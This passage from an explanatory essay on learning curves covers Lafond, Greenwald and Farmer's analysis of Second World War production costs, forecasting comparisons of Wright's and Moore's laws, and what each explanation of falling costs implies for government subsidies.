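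Thompson accepts that unit cost falls as cumulative output rises, and calls this one of the best-documented regularities in economics. But Thompson argues that nobody had "sufficiently supported" with direct evidence the step from this regularity to an organisational learning curve that firms can base their strategy on. This criticism is hard to answer for curves that cover a whole industry. The study of defects in a car plant provides direct evidence, since its authors could watch people find and fix problems, but only for one factory in one year.

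### Production for the Second World War

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, an analyst needs products whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to their cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found them in American war production. Military needs drove an almost thirtyfold increase in defence spending between 1940 and 1942, and a review board wrote in 1943 that in a war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". In 1940 the government had twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 it had only three: fast delivery, saving the best facilities for the hardest jobs, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery.

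Cost still had some influence on orders. The government may have preferred the cheaper of two similar airplanes, and a firm that performed well could expect more orders. But most manufacturers were working close to full capacity, so officials had little freedom to pick the cheapest.

Wartime data also include a steep fall in output, which peacetime data usually lack. Ford was making 400 M-20 armoured cars a month by September 1943 and far fewer by the following spring, yet hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. Mishina found, by contrast, that productivity at the B-17 plant stopped growing when Boeing scaled down production, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that this result does not generalise to the rest of their data.

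They assembled three sets of data:

- monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, of which 124 were for aircraft, 5 for ships and 23 for Ford products, mostly vehicles
- an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products
- monthly indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches, seven of which they used in the main analysis

Their main equation compares changes instead of levels:

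change in log cost = −a − b · (change in log experience)

The constant a is the expected monthly fall in cost when a product gains no new experience. All the products in a data set share the same a and b. The constant b measures how much faster, if at all, costs fall for products whose experience is growing quickly than for those whose production has nearly stopped. Another version of the equation adds the monthly rate of production.

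| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Average monthly growth in experience | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 20.1% | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 7.4% | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

For labour hours, b is 0.217. Multiplying b by the growth in experience gives a fall of 4.4 percent a month. The time trend adds 2.2 percent, for the total of 6.6 percent in the table. Across the three data sets, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that experience and the time trend were about equally important. Once they had allowed for both, the rate of production made almost no difference.

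The figure of "about half" is specific to the war, because the share of progress explained by experience depends on how fast experience was growing. If a product had the same a and b as the labour series but its experience grew by only 2 percent a month, experience would explain about a sixth of its progress. The learning rates are more useful for other settings, and in all three cases they fall when the equation includes time.

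The evidence that experience reduces labour hours is also stronger than the evidence that it reduces contract prices. The estimated effect on labour hours changes little when each product has its own time trend. The effect on contract prices disappears in the same test, although that result is too imprecise to rule out the original estimate.

It is also uncertain how much experience firms had before the war. For unit costs and contract prices, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer estimated it by broad category. American factories had built about 60,000 airplanes before the war and built about 300,000 during it, so they assigned each model prior experience equal to a fifth of its wartime output. For the P-61 Black Widow, with 680 built, this added 136 airplanes that had never been built. They made no such addition to the labour series, which makes early growth in experience look faster in those series.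 Other assumptions often gave time a larger role, but its share stayed below about 70 percent unless the assumptions were implausible.

A more basic limit is that "experience" here stands for anything that grew with a product's output. Large orders often brought new machinery, as at the Liberty shipyards, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no figures for research on individual products. Their study is therefore good evidence that large orders lowered costs, but weaker evidence on whether anyone learned. It also covers mostly mass-produced goods with fixed designs, so its findings may not apply to products such as solar panels, which have changed over the past twenty years.

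### Predicting costs without knowing the cause

An alternative to Wright's law for forecasting costs is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of how much is produced. Researchers have tested both by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterwards.

Nagy and colleagues did this for 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data each. They began with six formulas:

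| Formula | What cost depends on | How well it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative output | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative output one year earlier | Much like Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse than Wright, mainly at long range |
| Goddard | The current year's output | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative output and the current year's output | Worse at long range |
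| Nordhaus | Cumulative output and time | Large and inconsistent errors |

The Nordhaus formula fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. This is awkward because it is the only one of the six formulas that allows for both experience and time. When experience and time have moved together, small random variations in the data determine how much weight each one gets, and the forecast goes wrong as soon as they stop moving together.

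The differences between the other five were small. The size of the error depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the formula. To show how large errors can be, Nagy and colleagues used solar data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from panels on homes. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction, and 2 cents for 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

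Lafond, Bailey and colleagues ran a similar test on 51 technologies, but based each forecast on only five yearly changes to make as many forecasts as possible. Their Wright's law forecasts used actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have, yet were only slightly more accurate than those from Moore's law. The two methods also tended to err in the same direction.

Their method extends Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, which treats Moore's law as a steady trend plus random yearly shocks that never fade. In its simplest form, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, measured in logarithms, is

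K² · (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. For a ten-year forecast with m = 5, the bracket is 10 + 20, so two thirds of the squared error comes from misjudging the trend. If cumulative output grows at a constant rate, the same formula applies to Wright's law, with K measured around the experience curve. For solar modules, K is 0.153 under Moore's law and 0.145 under Wright's law. With m still at 5, the typical error after ten years is a factor of 2.3 under Moore's law and 2.2 under Wright's.

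These tests cannot show which law correctly identifies why costs fall, because the two laws make different forecasts only when the growth rate of cumulative output changes, and in these databases it rarely does. The tests also rely on published data, which probably favour products that succeeded, since a technology that never got cheaper would have found few buyers and left little data.

Other tests have given clearer answers, but they disagree. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth that found Wright's law far more accurate than a time trend. They also cite a 2016 study by Magee and colleagues of fields in which costs kept falling exponentially, as Moore's law would predict, even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially.

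Both laws can also underestimate how fast costs fall. In 2021 Meng and colleagues compared expert forecasts and models based on the two laws with the actual costs of six energy technologies. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, all the approaches tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

In November 2026, Baumgärtner and Farmer wrote that the best method of forecasting "remains an open question". They used Moore's law for their main solar forecast because it was simpler than Wright's law, which also requires a forecast of production. They expect the two laws' forecasts to diverge once the growth of solar and wind power slows.

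That slowdown would be a real test, but probably a slow one. In the earlier example, growth of the cumulative total drops from 30 to 5 percent a year. If yearly shocks were as large as those for solar modules, the two forecasts would move apart by about 9 percent a year, while the shocks would typically move costs by about 15 percent in the first year and by more as they accumulated. The gap between the forecasts would take about twelve years to reach twice the typical size of the accumulated shocks.

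### What each reading implies for subsidies

A government deciding on a subsidy needs to know whether cumulative production causes costs to fall, because it intends to change production. Suppose a product costs $100 and has followed the same trends as before, with cumulative output growing by 30 percent a year and cost falling by 10 percent. The table shows next year's cost under three explanations of the past fall. In the middle one, experience and time each account for half of it.

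| Reading | A normal year | A subsidy doubles the cumulative total, on top of normal growth | Production stops for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience only | $90 | $68 | $100 |
| Half experience, half time | $90 | $78 | $95 |
| Time only | $90 | $90 | $90 |

All three readings fit the past data equally well. If only experience matters, the subsidy makes the product 24 percent cheaper than it would otherwise have been, and later buyers may save enough to offset the subsidy's cost. Under the mixed reading, the reduction is 13 percent, so the subsidy still lowers the price, but a budget based on the measured slope would overestimate the savings. If only time matters, the government has bought many units at a high price without making later ones cheaper, and it would need another reason to buy them, such as cleaner air.

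Nordhaus warns that overestimating learning rates does more harm in computer models that choose the cheapest mix of technologies. In such a model, the full cost of a unit is its current cost minus the savings it will bring on later units. Too high a learning rate inflates those savings and makes the technology look cheaper than it is. The model therefore tends to select the technologies whose learning rates are most exaggerated, and to overstate the return on early investment in them.

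Even if costs follow a time trend, governments can still help to lower them. The trend reflects causes such as university research, better materials and progress in other industries, many of which governments can support. If most of the past fall in costs came from these sources, public money would do more good spent on research than on increasing sales. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer recommend combining targeted purchases with broader support for innovation.

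They also advise governments to stimulate demand only for products whose costs have fallen as experience grew. A product with no such record is probably a poor candidate, but having one does little to identify a good candidate, because Sahal's identity implies that almost any product that has become cheaper while selling more will have such a record. A government would learn more from periods when production changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost, such as a sudden large order or a long interruption. It could also ask engineers which changes made the product cheaper, as Nemet did for solar modules.

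Whether more production lowers costs also depends on the kind of improvement a product still needs. What's New Under the Sun notes that the evidence for learning by doing is best where a firm keeps adjusting a standard production process. If a technology can become cheap only through a completely different design or manufacturing method, buying more of the current version may do little to help develop it.
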